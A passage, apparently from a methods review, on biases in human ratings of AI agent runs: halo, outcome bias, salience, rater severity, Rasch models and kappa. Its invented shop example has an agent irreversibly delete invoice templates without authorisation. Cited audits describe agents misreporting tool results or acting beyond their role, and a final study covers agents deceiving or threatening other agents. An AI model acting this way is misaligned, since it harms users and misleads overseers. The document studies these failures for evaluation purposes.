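(0.2 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.35

A halo could go unnoticed if the impression had a smaller variance. At a variance of 0.125, the noise lowers the correlation by as much as the halo raises it, so the observed correlation equals the true value of 0.2. A researcher who compared the two correlations would conclude that there was no halo.

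Under the model, observed correlations are also a poor guide to true ones. Raising the true correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise the correlation between ratings only half as much, from 0.35 to 0.55. This fits the experiment in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, in which participants rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo, and only extreme differences reliably changed the correlations in their ratings.

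The model also treats the impression as an addition whose size doesn't depend on how closely the true qualities are related. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found support for this in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, as true halo and halo error were unrelated in their data.

The amount of halo a rater shows varies with what they are rating, so a project can't measure it once and subtract it. In *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992), when the same raters saw different behaviour on two occasions, their halo errors correlated at only about .20. The errors were moderately stable only when the people being rated and the recorded behaviour both stayed the same. A test on ten practice runs would therefore be a weak guide to how much halo a rater will show on the next ten.

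### Averaging over qualities and over raters

Projects often average the scores for separate qualities into an overall rating. Averaging reduces noise because random errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove the effect of the rater's general impression, which pushes every score in the same direction.

In a single score from the model, true quality contributes 1 to the variance, the impression 0.5 and noise 0.5, so the impression makes up a quarter of the total. In the average of four qualities, noise falls to 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. The true part also falls, to (1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.4, because the qualities are only weakly correlated and partly cancel out. The impression stays at 0.5 and now makes up 49% of the variance. Having the same person score more qualities would increase that share further.

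Averaging over raters works better, but it reduces only the part of the impression that raters don't share. If five raters form unrelated impressions of a run, the variance of the average impression falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If all five form the same impression, the variance stays at 0.5 while the noise shrinks, so the averaged scores on different criteria correlate more strongly than any one rater's scores.

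| Scores | Correlation between two qualities |
|---|---|
| True qualities | 0.20 |
| One rater, no impression | 0.13 |
| One rater, with impression | 0.35 |
| Average of five raters, separate impressions | 0.25 |
| Average of five raters, same impression | 0.44 |

A similar calculation can detect halo by correlating one rater's scores for instructions with a different rater's scores for code. If the raters' impressions are separate, the correlation is 0.2 / 2 = 0.10, far below the 0.35 within a single rater, and the gap is evidence of halo. If the raters share an impression, the correlation across raters is also 0.35, so this method can't detect the halo.

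Raters probably share impressions more often when they score agent runs than when they score office workers. One manager may be friends with an employee whom another barely knows, but everyone who rates a transcript reads the same polished prose and closing summary. Five raters who all trusted the summary at step 60 would agree, and their average score would be no better than a single rater's score on the points the summary misrepresented. To detect this kind of halo, a researcher has to change what causes the impression, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

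### Memory, halo and accuracy

If people forget details but keep a general impression, ratings from memory should contain more halo and be less accurate. Murphy and Balzer (1986), in *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations*, tested this with two groups of undergraduates (46 and 36). The students watched four videotapes of graduate students lecturing. They rated half of the tapes immediately and the others from memory the next day.

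The ratings from memory showed more halo but were also more accurate. Murphy and Balzer suggest that a general impression can contain more valid information than a rater has straight after watching, when irrelevant details are still fresh.

Ratings can have more halo and less error at the same time. Suppose, for example, that two qualities each have a true variance of 1, their true correlation is 0.6, and the rater sees each only through noise with a variance of 1. The qualities and the rater's readings are both expressed as differences from the average run.

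- A rater who scores each quality from its own reading does best by halving that reading. The average squared error is 0.50, and the two scores correlate at 0.30.
- A rater who gives the quality's own reading a weight of 0.45, and the reading for the other quality a weight of 0.16, has an average squared error of 0.45. The scores now correlate at 0.79, well above the true 0.6.

The second rater has more halo and is more accurate, because one quality really does carry information about the other.

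The second rater does worse than the first on runs that are strong in one quality and weak in another. Suppose a run is 2 points above average for code and 2 below for care with files, and the readings are exact. The first rater scores care with files 1 point below average, and the second only about 0.6 below. Safety reviewers are looking for this kind of run, capable work with a dangerous step in it, so a habit that improves accuracy over a whole batch may still be bad for safety review.

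The benefit of a delay is also uncertain. Tallarigo reports that Murphy and Balzer's gain was in stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy, which in Cronbach's scheme concern the profile of strengths and weaknesses. In Tallarigo's own experiment, ratings made after two days had more halo error and ranked the performers less accurately, although most effects of delay were weak. The raters were students scoring videotapes, and neither experiment is a reason to have raters wait before scoring a transcript.

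*Appraisal Ratings, Halo, and Selection*, a field study of sales staff, found that supervisors' ratings were largely global impressions but still useful as measures of overall performance. This supports the view that halo doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) reviewed the research, judged every major element of the traditional view of halo to be wrong or problematic, and called for a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied studies.

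### Confident writing and factual errors

The clearest evidence of halo in ratings of AI comes from short answers by models that are several generations old. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check answers for a list of errors, such as false statements, irrelevance and self-contradiction.

Some of the answers were attention checks that belonged to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither depends on which question came with the answer. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then expected to find other errors. The written instructions asked raters to judge each type of error separately and gave the example of an answer that is correct but irrelevant, but this was not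 enough to prevent halo.

A second experiment varied how confident the answers sounded. Hidden instructions told five models, including Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality, and a third rated style. The style ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

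The instructions could also change how many errors the models really made, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The percentages below are the shares of answers with a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
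| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The error rate they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

The researchers' column is based on only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could be chance. The gap of 22 percentage points in the bottom row is much too large to be chance. Confidence may not explain the whole pattern, though, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims, which would make them easier to check. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they labelled the answers, and they describe their labels as a useful estimate but not strictly unbiased.

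Low effort probably contributed as well. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they received £0.60 per pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Checking facts takes much longer than noticing whether an answer sounds confident.

Expertise seems to help. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions and deliberately add flaws to some of them. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Raters chose between pairs of answers, and Wu and Aji converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

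Crowdworkers preferred long answers with several major errors to short correct ones. The Elo ratings were 1025 and 970, which corresponds to the long answers winning about 58% of direct comparisons. Experts, who all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, preferred the short correct answers by 1029 to 892, or about 69% of comparisons. The experts judged only 200 pairs in total, so their figures are rough. Some crowdworkers may also have noticed the errors and still preferred the long answers for their detail.

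Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, say that halo leads raters to mistake fluency for truth. Of the 19 papers they reviewed from leading medical journals, 9 used opinion scales to measure whether a model's answers were correct and complete. Researchers who use such a scale could credit a model with a doctor's knowledge because it writes as fluently as a doctor.

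All of these raters read short, self-contained answers. In a long agent run, confident writing has more chances to mislead raters, because the agent comments on its work at almost every step and checking a claim means finding the right tool result among dozens. But the tool results are part of the record, so a rater can see a failed test next to the claim it contradicts. The size of the effect could also depend on how much agents differ in style. If every agent in a comparison sounds equally confident, that confidence will hide errors in all their runs but won't favour one agent over another.

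### Knowing how the run ended

A rater's general impression can also come from the run's result, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. Raters who know that a run succeeded may see its earlier steps as more careful than they were, and those who know it failed may see reasonable steps as foolish.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the thinking behind his physician's decision to go ahead on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the description said the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it said the man died.

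Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings for the success and failure versions differed by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. Even among participants who said outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64.

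A variation on the shop example shows the same problem. Suppose the customers who had withdrawn consent happened to be exactly the ones who had closed their accounts. The exported file would then be correct even though the agent confused the two groups at step 8. A rater who checked the file would rightly record that the owner got the right list, but might also judge that the agent had read the request sensibly at step 8. The agent made the same mistake as before, and the export will go wrong as soon as a customer withdraws consent but keeps the account.

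But outcomes are often evidence about the process, as Baron and Hershey themselves point out. If the person who made a decision knew things that the judge doesn't, a bad result is a reason to suspect that the decision was bad. Suppose that half of all agent runs are careful, and that careful runs succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 40%. A rater who can't follow the code should then take the outcome into account, putting the chance that a run was careful at 67% if it succeeded and 25% if it failed.

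The reply weakens as the rater learns more about the process. In the bypass case, the students knew the odds that the physician knew, so they learned nothing more about the decision from the man's death. Similarly, anyone can judge the deletion at step 21 from the transcript alone. If the owner later finds copies of the invoice templates on an old laptop, the damage is smaller, but the deletion was just as careless. The outcome remains fair evidence when the rater can't assess a step, such as an unfamiliar database command, or when the developer hides the agent's reasoning.

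Outcomes also affect which steps raters examine. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. Similarly, raters reread the transcript of a failed run to find the cause, but have little reason to reread a successful one. The experts who labelled runs for *AgentRewardBench* answered questions about both success and side effects, and a good result could have made them search less hard for side effects. If so, careless steps would go unlabelled mainly in successful runs, the ones developers are most likely to use as training examples.

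The lucky version of the shop run suggests a way to measure outcome bias in ratings of agents. A researcher could pair the same sixty steps with two customer databases, one in which the two groups of customers coincide and one in which they differ. The transcripts would be identical except for a final check of the exported file, which would pass with the first database and fail with the second. Each rater would see one version, along with a note explaining what the owner meant by withdrawn consent, and would score the agent's reading of the request at step 8. Because of the note, raters would not need to infer anything from the result, so any difference in average score between the two groups of raters would be outcome bias.

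## Salience: vivid events and quiet mistakes

Overweighting vivid events and missing quiet ones, the two parts of salience error, are separate failures. Suppose a rater takes points off for each mistake in a run. The total penalty is then

P = Σ dᵢvᵢsᵢ

- sᵢ is the severity of mistake i, meaning the points it deserves.
- dᵢ is 1 if the rater notices the mistake and 0 otherwise.
- vᵢ is the factor by which vividness changes the penalty. For a fair rater it is always 1.

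Suppose that in the invented shop run, the program also crashes at step 30, filling the screen with red error text, and the agent fixes the fault at step 31. A fair rater deducts 1 point for the crash, 3 for the misread request at step 8 and 5 for the deletion at step 21, for a total of 9. Another rater misses the misread request and deducts 1.5 times the fair amount for the two vivid events, the crash and the deletion. That total is also 9 (1.5 + 7.5), because the two errors cancel out.

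### The peak-end rule

The peak-end rule, that people give extra weight to the most intense moment and the last one, comes from research on how they remember their own experiences. In early experiments, people were more willing to repeat a painful experience, such as holding a hand in very cold water, if it ended slightly less painfully, even when the gentler ending made it longer. Psychologists call this disregard for length "duration neglect."

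Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of .581 between the peak-end moments of an episode and people's later evaluations of it. These moments had a stronger effect than the beginning or the trend over the episode, and duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak-end moments did.

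This last result limits what we can conclude from the .581 correlation. Episodes with a high peak or a good ending usually have a high average too, so people who averaged their experiences would also produce a sizeable correlation.

A later study, *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025), gives the figures needed to check this. Its 1,889 participants reported how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks, and 374 of them then estimated their average answer. The estimates correlated at .74 with the true average, which in turn correlated at .57 with the happiest single moment. If that moment had no influence of its own, it should correlate with the estimates at about .74 × .57 = .42, and it did. Everyone also rated the statement "In general, I feel happy", and this rating correlated at .68 with the true average. The same calculation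 gives .68 × .57 = .39, but the rating's actual correlation with the happiest moment was .48, so that moment did have some influence of its own on the rating.

Scharbert and colleagues tested 18 peak and end effects, holding the average constant, and found 10 statistically significant. For the general statement, adding the best and last moments to the average raised explained variance only from 45.7% to 48.1%. When people estimated their average answer, single moments had no reliable effect, although the best day and the best week still did. Tully and Meyvis (2016) had already argued in *Questioning the end effect* that people do not inherently overweight endings.

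### Reading about events instead of living through them

Research on the peak-end rule can't show whether raters of agent runs would judge an event by how strongly it strikes them or by how much damage it does. In a painful medical procedure the two are nearly the same, because the pain is part of what the patient is judging, and an outsider can hardly say how much weight the most painful moment deserves. In a transcript, an event can strike the reader strongly and do little damage, or the reverse. A rater of the shop run is supposed to judge what the agent did to the shop, not the jolt of seeing a delete command.

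An experiment could vary the harm from a deletion separately from its visibility. The agent would delete either irreplaceable invoice templates or temporary files that the program can recreate, using either a command that prints a long list of the deleted files or a copy command with an option that deletes them silently. Each rater would see one of the four versions, and half the raters of each version would also get a note pointing out the deletion. Everyone with the note knows about the deletion, so if those raters still judge the deletion with the printed list more harshly than the silent one, they are giving the list too much weight. If raters who see a silent deletion are more lenient without the note, some of them probably missed it, though the note might also make raters harsher by drawing attention to the deletion.

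Duration neglect could do more harm in ratings of agents than in memories of a holiday, because taking too long is often the agent's mistake. An agent that repeats the same failed search eight times wastes more money than one that fails once and tries something else, but none of the eight searches stands out to a rater.

### One poor reply

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected 695 conversations between 109 employees of a technology company and chatbots built on older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. After each conversation, the user rated the empathy of every reply, then of the chatbot overall. Conversations with at least one poor reply got much lower overall ratings. The difference was 1.142 standard deviations, or 0.66 points on a five-point scale after adjustment for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics.

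Plain averaging could explain the result, without one bad moment spoiling the whole conversation, if conversations with one poor reply often had a second. A poor reply lowers the average rating of the replies, and the adjustment did not include that average. The conversations had about ten replies each, and users considered empathy relevant to only 46% of them, or about 4.6 per conversation. If one of those gets a 2 and the others get a 4, the average falls by 2 / 4.6 = 0.43 points. With two poor replies it falls by 0.87, which is more than the whole observed difference. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, with 11.7 turns on average against 9.5, which gave more opportunities for another one.

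Users rated the replies only after the conversation ended, so those who already disliked the chatbot might also have marked individual replies down, which would be halo. Adding the average reply rating to the regression would help separate overweighting from averaging, but it would not rule out halo. Suh and colleagues' result is consistent with salience error but is not good evidence for it. The users were also judging how the chatbot had treated them, which is closer to judging an experience than to reviewing a transcript.

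### Mistakes that don't stand out

*Beyond Final Answers*, the audit of industrial workflows, gives an example of a quiet mistake. An agent had to check a cooling system's water flow for anomalies. The detection tool returned an empty result, but the final answer reported that there were anomalies. To catch this, a reader has to notice that the result is missing.

Zhang and colleagues describe a trip-planning run with an error that is even harder to catch. At step 73, the agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. In a later check, it corrected an unrelated error in the budget for food and activities but not the hotel total. A rater who sees the agent catch one mistake in the budget has some reason to trust the rest of it.

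The industrial audit sorted false statements and unsupported actions into five types. Human reviewers labelled the 225 runs without seeing a model judge's verdicts. The counts below show how many runs the reviewers and the judge each flagged for each type.

| Type | What goes wrong | Reviewers | Judge | Both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 49 | 42 | 33 | 0.66 |
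| Procedural | The agent skips or invents a required step | 95 | 104 | 78 | 0.61 |
| Factual | A claim contradicts the data | 65 | 74 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Logical | A conclusion doesn't follow | 21 | 10 | 4 | 0.21 |
| Referential | The agent cites something that never appeared | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0.18 |

Agreement on logical and referential errors was only slight. The audit's explanation is that finding these errors requires reasoning across steps, while the other three types are visible locally. That doesn't quite fit the audit's definitions, under which raters must know the whole prescribed workflow to spot a procedural error and each agent's role to spot a scope error. Another explanation is that raters know what to check when they have a workflow and a list of roles, but nothing in a transcript marks the sentence that refers to a result the agent never obtained.

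The audit uses the human labels as its reference, so the low kappas don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed. In six runs only the judge found a logical error, and the audit counts all six as false alarms. Some may well be, since the judge often mistook simple repetition for a false statement, but the reviewers overlooked any that are real.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches, and the same method can estimate how many runs contain logical errors. If all six of the judge's extra findings were wrong, the reviewers caught all 4 of the errors it correctly found, and there is no sign that they missed any. If all six were right, the reviewers caught only 4 of 10. At that rate, the 21 runs they flagged would be 40% of the true total, or about 52. This method assumes that the judge and the reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to miss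 the same subtle errors, 52 is too low. Any estimate from such small numbers is rough, but a third reader could narrow the range considerably by checking the six disputed runs.

### Which errors need close reading

In *TRAIL*, raters labelled every step in sequence and found 841 errors in 148 runs, an average of 5.7 per run. They rated each error's impact as low, medium or high, and these ratings don't always match how noticeable the error is. In one example, a service refused a request because the agent had made too many, which produced an explicit error message. The raters gave this error a medium impact. In another, the agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request on the screen. The raters gave this error a high impact, although nothing crashed.

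Reviewers checked the labels of 63 runs and changed them on just over 5% of spans (single model or tool calls). The changes show which errors were hard to label. In the software tasks, a third of the changes involved resource abuse, such as repeating a tool call needlessly, and another fifth involved unsupported statements in the agent's own text. In the research tasks, these two categories made up 42% of the changes, and searches for irrelevant information made up another 19%. Formatting errors are common in the dataset but were not among the most frequent changes. A rater can usually see a formatting error in one place, but has to compare several steps to recognise a pointless repetition.

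Most spans contain no error, so the 5% is weaker evidence of high agreement than *TRAIL* suggests. If the 63 runs had the usual share of faulty spans, the reviewers made roughly one change for every six faulty spans. The 5% also combines errors the first rater missed with errors the first rater put in the wrong category, so it isn't a miss rate.

Reading every step closely is not enough on its own. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) used a model to evaluate a *TRAIL* run in which human raters had found four problems. The model found some invented figures both when it looked at single steps and when it looked at the run as a whole. It found a malformed tool call only when looking at single steps, and a poor search and a series of wasteful repetitions only when looking at the whole run. A person who reads in only one of these ways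 could miss the same kinds of problem.

### Errors that raters missed

Other studies reveal little about what people overlook. Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) report in *AgentCompass* that their company's tool found real errors, including safety problems, that *TRAIL*'s raters had missed. Their claim is plausible, but the analysis is qualitative and gives no miss rate.

Some projects use labeling rules that are likely to remove quiet mistakes from their data. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people inspect each step independently and counted a step as an error only if all three marked it and gave evidence. This keeps out subjective complaints, as intended. But suppose each person notices a vivid error 95% of the time and a quiet one 60% of the time. All three would notice the vivid error in 0.95³ = 86% of cases and the quiet one in 0.6³ = 22%. The rule would therefore widen the gap between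 vivid and quiet errors, and label 78% of the quiet ones as correct steps. Agreement among the three on what was an error had a kappa of 0.54, so such losses are probably common.

The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages, and the project judged it too slow to read each one unguided. Instead, a model proposed suspicious passages, and one person verified each proposal and could move the critical step to an earlier point. This saves time, but with only one person per run, the project cannot estimate how many errors both the model and the person missed.

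Working backwards may help people find the quiet cause of a visible failure. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) started from the failing test, found the step that had produced the error, and kept tracing back through the decisions that had led to it until they reached one with no error before it. They could also compare the run with the correct solution. On the runs that two people labelled, their agreement about the critical step had a kappa of 0.73. Zhang and colleagues' raters, who also knew that each run had failed, named the same step in only 40% of pairs. The runs, the measures and the help available all differed, so the difference in agreement can't be attributed to the method alone.

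It also needs a visible failure to start from. In the shop run, every test passes, and even a failing test of the export page would not lead back to the deleted templates.

### When one event should decide the rating

Raters are sometimes right to give a single event a large weight. If 59 steps of the shop run deserved a 5 for care with files and the deletion deserved a 1, their average would be 4.93, which is far too high for an agent that destroyed a folder. The deletion should decide this rating because the owner didn't authorise it and can't get the templates back. A rater who followed the peak-end rule would give a similar rating, but for a bad reason, and would also mark the agent down heavily for the crash at step 30, which did no lasting harm.

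Failing a run for any error, however, is too strict. By default, Madvil and colleagues' system fails a run if any step fails, although users can choose other rules. *TRAIL*'s raters found at least one error in 144 of their 148 runs, so a rule that failed every run with an error would fail 97% of them and hardly distinguish between agents.

Setting severity weights in advance is a better way to separate importance from vividness. Before anyone reads a run, the project decides how many points to deduct for each kind of consequence. The invented penalties at the start of this section follow such a scale.

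| What the mistake left behind | Points |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the agent repaired it | 1 |
| A fault that the owner can still correct | 3 |
| A permanent loss that the owner did not authorise | 5 |

The rater now has to check facts, such as whether a backup exists, instead of deciding how bad the event feels. Raters can still put a vivid event in too high a row, but a colleague can check the facts and correct them. The rows should describe consequences rather than actions, because deleting a folder is trivial if the program can recreate it. Someone who knows the owner's needs should set the points, since a lost template may matter more to one shop than to another.

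Adding up the points, though, would make five repaired crashes count against a run as much as the lost folder. A project can prevent this by giving the lowest rating for side effects to any run that causes an unauthorised permanent loss, whatever else happened.

Fixed weights also don't correct for mistakes the rater never saw. In the formula, they return v to 1 but don't change d. The rater who missed the misreading at step 8 had reached the correct penalty of 9 only by overreacting to the crash and the deletion. With fixed weights, the same rater takes off 6, which is 3 too few. A project that introduces severity weights should therefore also measure how many mistakes its raters miss, for example by planting known quiet mistakes in some runs and counting how many the raters find.

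## Differences in strictness, and what agreement hides

A rater's strictness does little harm when one person compares two runs, but it matters much more when different people rate them. For example, a company that switches to stricter raters halfway through the year may wrongly conclude that its agent has got worse.

### Three reviewers of one interviewing agent

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a case where a change of reviewers hid an improvement. They studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches roughly two weeks apart. An interview is closer to a long conversation than to a transcript of tool calls, so the figures apply to coding or web agents only by analogy.

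The reviewers used a checklist with nine groups of items, which Zhang and Esposito call families. These include latency (how long the agent takes to respond), conversation structure, audio quality and video freezes. A recording's score for a family is the share of items it passed, and its index is the average of the nine family scores. Reviewers also gave an overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or lost data.

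Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until late May. Reviewer B then joined and took about half of each later batch. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings, all from one batch.

Within the same batches, B's index scores were on average 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The batch that a recording came from, which reflects everything that changed about the agent from one fortnight to the next, explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Knowing who had watched a recording was therefore much more useful for predicting its score than knowing when the interview took place. (Most of the variance came from neither, because individual interviews differed a lot.)

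The raw average stayed almost flat over the five months, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers and smoothed out noise, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations. Their model of a batch average is simple:

average score = state of the agent + (share of the batch that B scored × B's severity) + noise

In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, or 43%. B's severity of −0.79 therefore lowered the batch's raw average by 0.34. The adjusted score was 0.48 higher than on 9 May, when A still worked alone, but the raw average was only 0.13 higher because B's stricter scoring offset most of the improvement.

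Two other results support the adjusted figure. A's scores, taken alone, rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, which a change of reviewers can't explain. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which suggests that candidates had fewer problems, or at least complained less.

### Strict about pauses, lenient about failures

B was stricter about some things than others. The gap between the two reviewers was −1.40 standard deviations for latency but only −0.13 for conversation structure, and they largely agreed about freezes and about whether sound and picture matched. Zhang and Esposito attribute this to reviewers differing more on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, than on whether an event happened.

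B also flagged critical failures in fewer recordings, 2.0% against A's 5.0%. Some of that gap arose because A had also scored the earlier batches; within the same batches, it was 2.2 percentage points. The two reviewers' overall impressions were about the same. A company that corrected all of B's scores by the same amount would therefore correct latency too little and conversation structure too much. Without any correction, it might have its engineers shorten pauses that bother only B.

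The gap on the index was negative in all nine batches that A and B shared, but it ranged from −0.53 to −0.90, more than chance would explain. The gap on critical failures shrank from 7.2 percentage points in late May to less than one point from mid-July. Critical failures became rarer over the summer, which is a simpler explanation for the smaller gap than B becoming stricter about them. Two reviewers can't differ by seven points on something that each finds in only 2 or 3% of recordings.

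The study covers one agent at one company, and nearly all of its evidence on severity comes from two people. It also depends on assumptions that Zhang and Esposito could test only in part:

- Within each batch, A and B received equally difficult recordings. The counts imply that every recording had just one reviewer, so nobody could compare their scores for the same interview.
- The interviews stayed comparable over time. Company records show that software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and that fewer applicants came through referrals from June.
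- The reviewers' standards didn't drift together. If both had become more generous over the summer, the scores would have risen without any change in the agent.

A company could test the last assumption by mixing some unmarked old recordings into each new batch. This would show how much the reviewers differed, but not which of them was right about the agent.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have a similar problem when different examiners mark essays. A standard tool for it is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in a 1989 book and which builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that can shift a score, such as the run, the quality that the rater is judging, or the rater. The model is

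ln(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = Bₙ − Dᵢ − Cⱼ − Fₖ

- Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater j gives run n a score of k for quality i, and Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the probability of the score one point lower. The left side is therefore the logarithm of the odds of the higher score against the lower one.
- Bₙ is how good the run is.
- Dᵢ is how hard it is to score well on this quality.
- Cⱼ is the severity of the rater.
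- Fₖ is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to a score of k. On many scales, for example, the step from 4 to 5 is harder than the step from 2 to 3.

All four terms on the right are in logits, so a rater who is one logit stricter has the same effect on a score as a run that is one logit worse.

Suppose raters only pass or fail a run, D and F are both 0, a lenient rater has a severity of −0.5, and a strict rater has a severity of 0.5. The chance that each rater passes the run is then as follows.

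| Run | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | 62% | 38% |
| B = 2 | 92% | 82% |
| B = 4 | 99% | 97% |

The raters are always one logit apart, but the difference shows clearly only on borderline runs. This could be why, as critical failures became rare, A and B came to flag them at similar rates. Zhang and Esposito fit a model that adds a fixed amount for each reviewer, which is easier to explain than a Rasch model but suits rare events less well.

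In the basic version, each rater has one severity for all qualities, which would have been wrong for B. Researchers can add a term for each combination of rater and quality, but they need more ratings to estimate these terms. Zhang and Esposito dealt with this by estimating the reviewers' effects separately for each family.

The model can correct only for differences between raters. If every rater of the invented shop run overlooks the deleted folder, their scores will look like those for a careful run, and the estimate of B for care with files will be too high.

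### Why raters have to overlap

Suppose one rater gives 50 runs of an old agent an average score of 4.0, and a second rater gives 50 runs of a new agent an average of 3.2. The new agent may be worse by 0.8 points, the second rater may be stricter by 0.8 points, or both may be partly true. In the Rasch model, adding one logit to both the second rater's severity and the quality of every run they scored leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so scoring more runs in the same way can't show how much of the gap comes from the agent and how much from the rater.

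When two raters score the same runs, the average difference between their scores estimates the difference in their severity, because the quality of the runs cancels out. The estimate is more precise with more shared runs. If the difference between the two scores for a run has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average difference has a standard error of 0.25 points with ten shared runs and 0.13 with forty.

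If Ana shares runs with Ben, and Ben shares others with Chloe, a researcher can compare Ana with Chloe through Ben, so not every pair of raters has to share runs. But the errors add up along the chain. With forty shared runs at each link, the standard error of the comparison between Ana and Chloe is 0.18. If two groups of raters have no link, their scores are on separate scales.

The interview reviewers scored different recordings from the same batches. Comparing their average scores can still show how much they differ in strictness if the recordings in each batch are assigned at random, because each reviewer's share should then be equally good on average. But individual interviews differ so much that this comparison needs many recordings. A and B each scored about a thousand in the batches they shared. If they had scored only 20 each, the standard error of the gap between their averages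 would have been about 0.28, and a true gap of 0.79 could easily have come out as 0.3 or 1.3. Projects that rate long agent runs often have only a few hundred in total, so they should have raters score some of the same runs.

Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters, keeping at least one rater the same across all batches, and estimating the differences between raters before reporting any trend. They would treat a new version of a model judge as a new rater, since models also differ in strictness.

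### What kappa corrects for

Most projects that have two people rate the same runs use them to report agreement, not severity. The simplest figure is the share of runs on which the raters gave the same answer. This can be high by chance, so many researchers report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

- pₒ is the share of runs on which the raters agreed.
- pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each gave every answer as often as they really did but at random.

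In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, graduate students in AI judged whether agents had completed long computer tasks. For the agent OpenCUA-72B, two students agreed on 98.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.86. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, agreement was slightly lower, at 97.7%, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.88.

This is because OpenCUA-72B rarely succeeded. It completed 5.1% of the tasks, and two raters who passed runs at random at that rate would agree on 0.051² + 0.949² = 90% of them, mostly because both failed the run. The students could therefore exceed chance agreement by less than 10 percentage points. The Qwen agent succeeded more often, so chance agreement was lower. Because OpenCUA-72B had so few successes, kappa also depends heavily on a few runs, and the difference between 0.86 and 0.88 means little.

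Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report similarly high agreement on whether runs were safe in *LPS-BENCH*. Two project members with backgrounds in agent safety independently read 216 complete runs of agents using simulated tools and labelled each run as safe, unsafe or a technical failure. They agreed on 210 (97%).

Chen and colleagues give no kappa, but their other results allow a rough estimate. The runs came in equal numbers from three models, whose average safety rates across the benchmark's nine types of risk were about 79%, 15% and 6%. About a third of the sample was therefore probably safe. Ignoring technical failures, chance agreement would be 0.33² + 0.67² = 56%, and kappa would be about 0.94, so chance can't explain much of the agreement.

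### Why crowd raters agreed less

Agreement was much lower in Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Inter-Agent Influence*, which tested whether AI agents can persuade, deceive or threaten one another. In most conversations, one agent tried to get another to approve a flawed proposal, such as code with a security hole. A model labelled the conversations, and 247 crowd raters checked its labels on 300 of them. Two people rated each of 53 conversations, so their ratings can be compared.

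The raters first answered yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had refused an instruction, tried to persuade, made a threat or changed its proposal. They then judged whether the model had labelled particular statements correctly.

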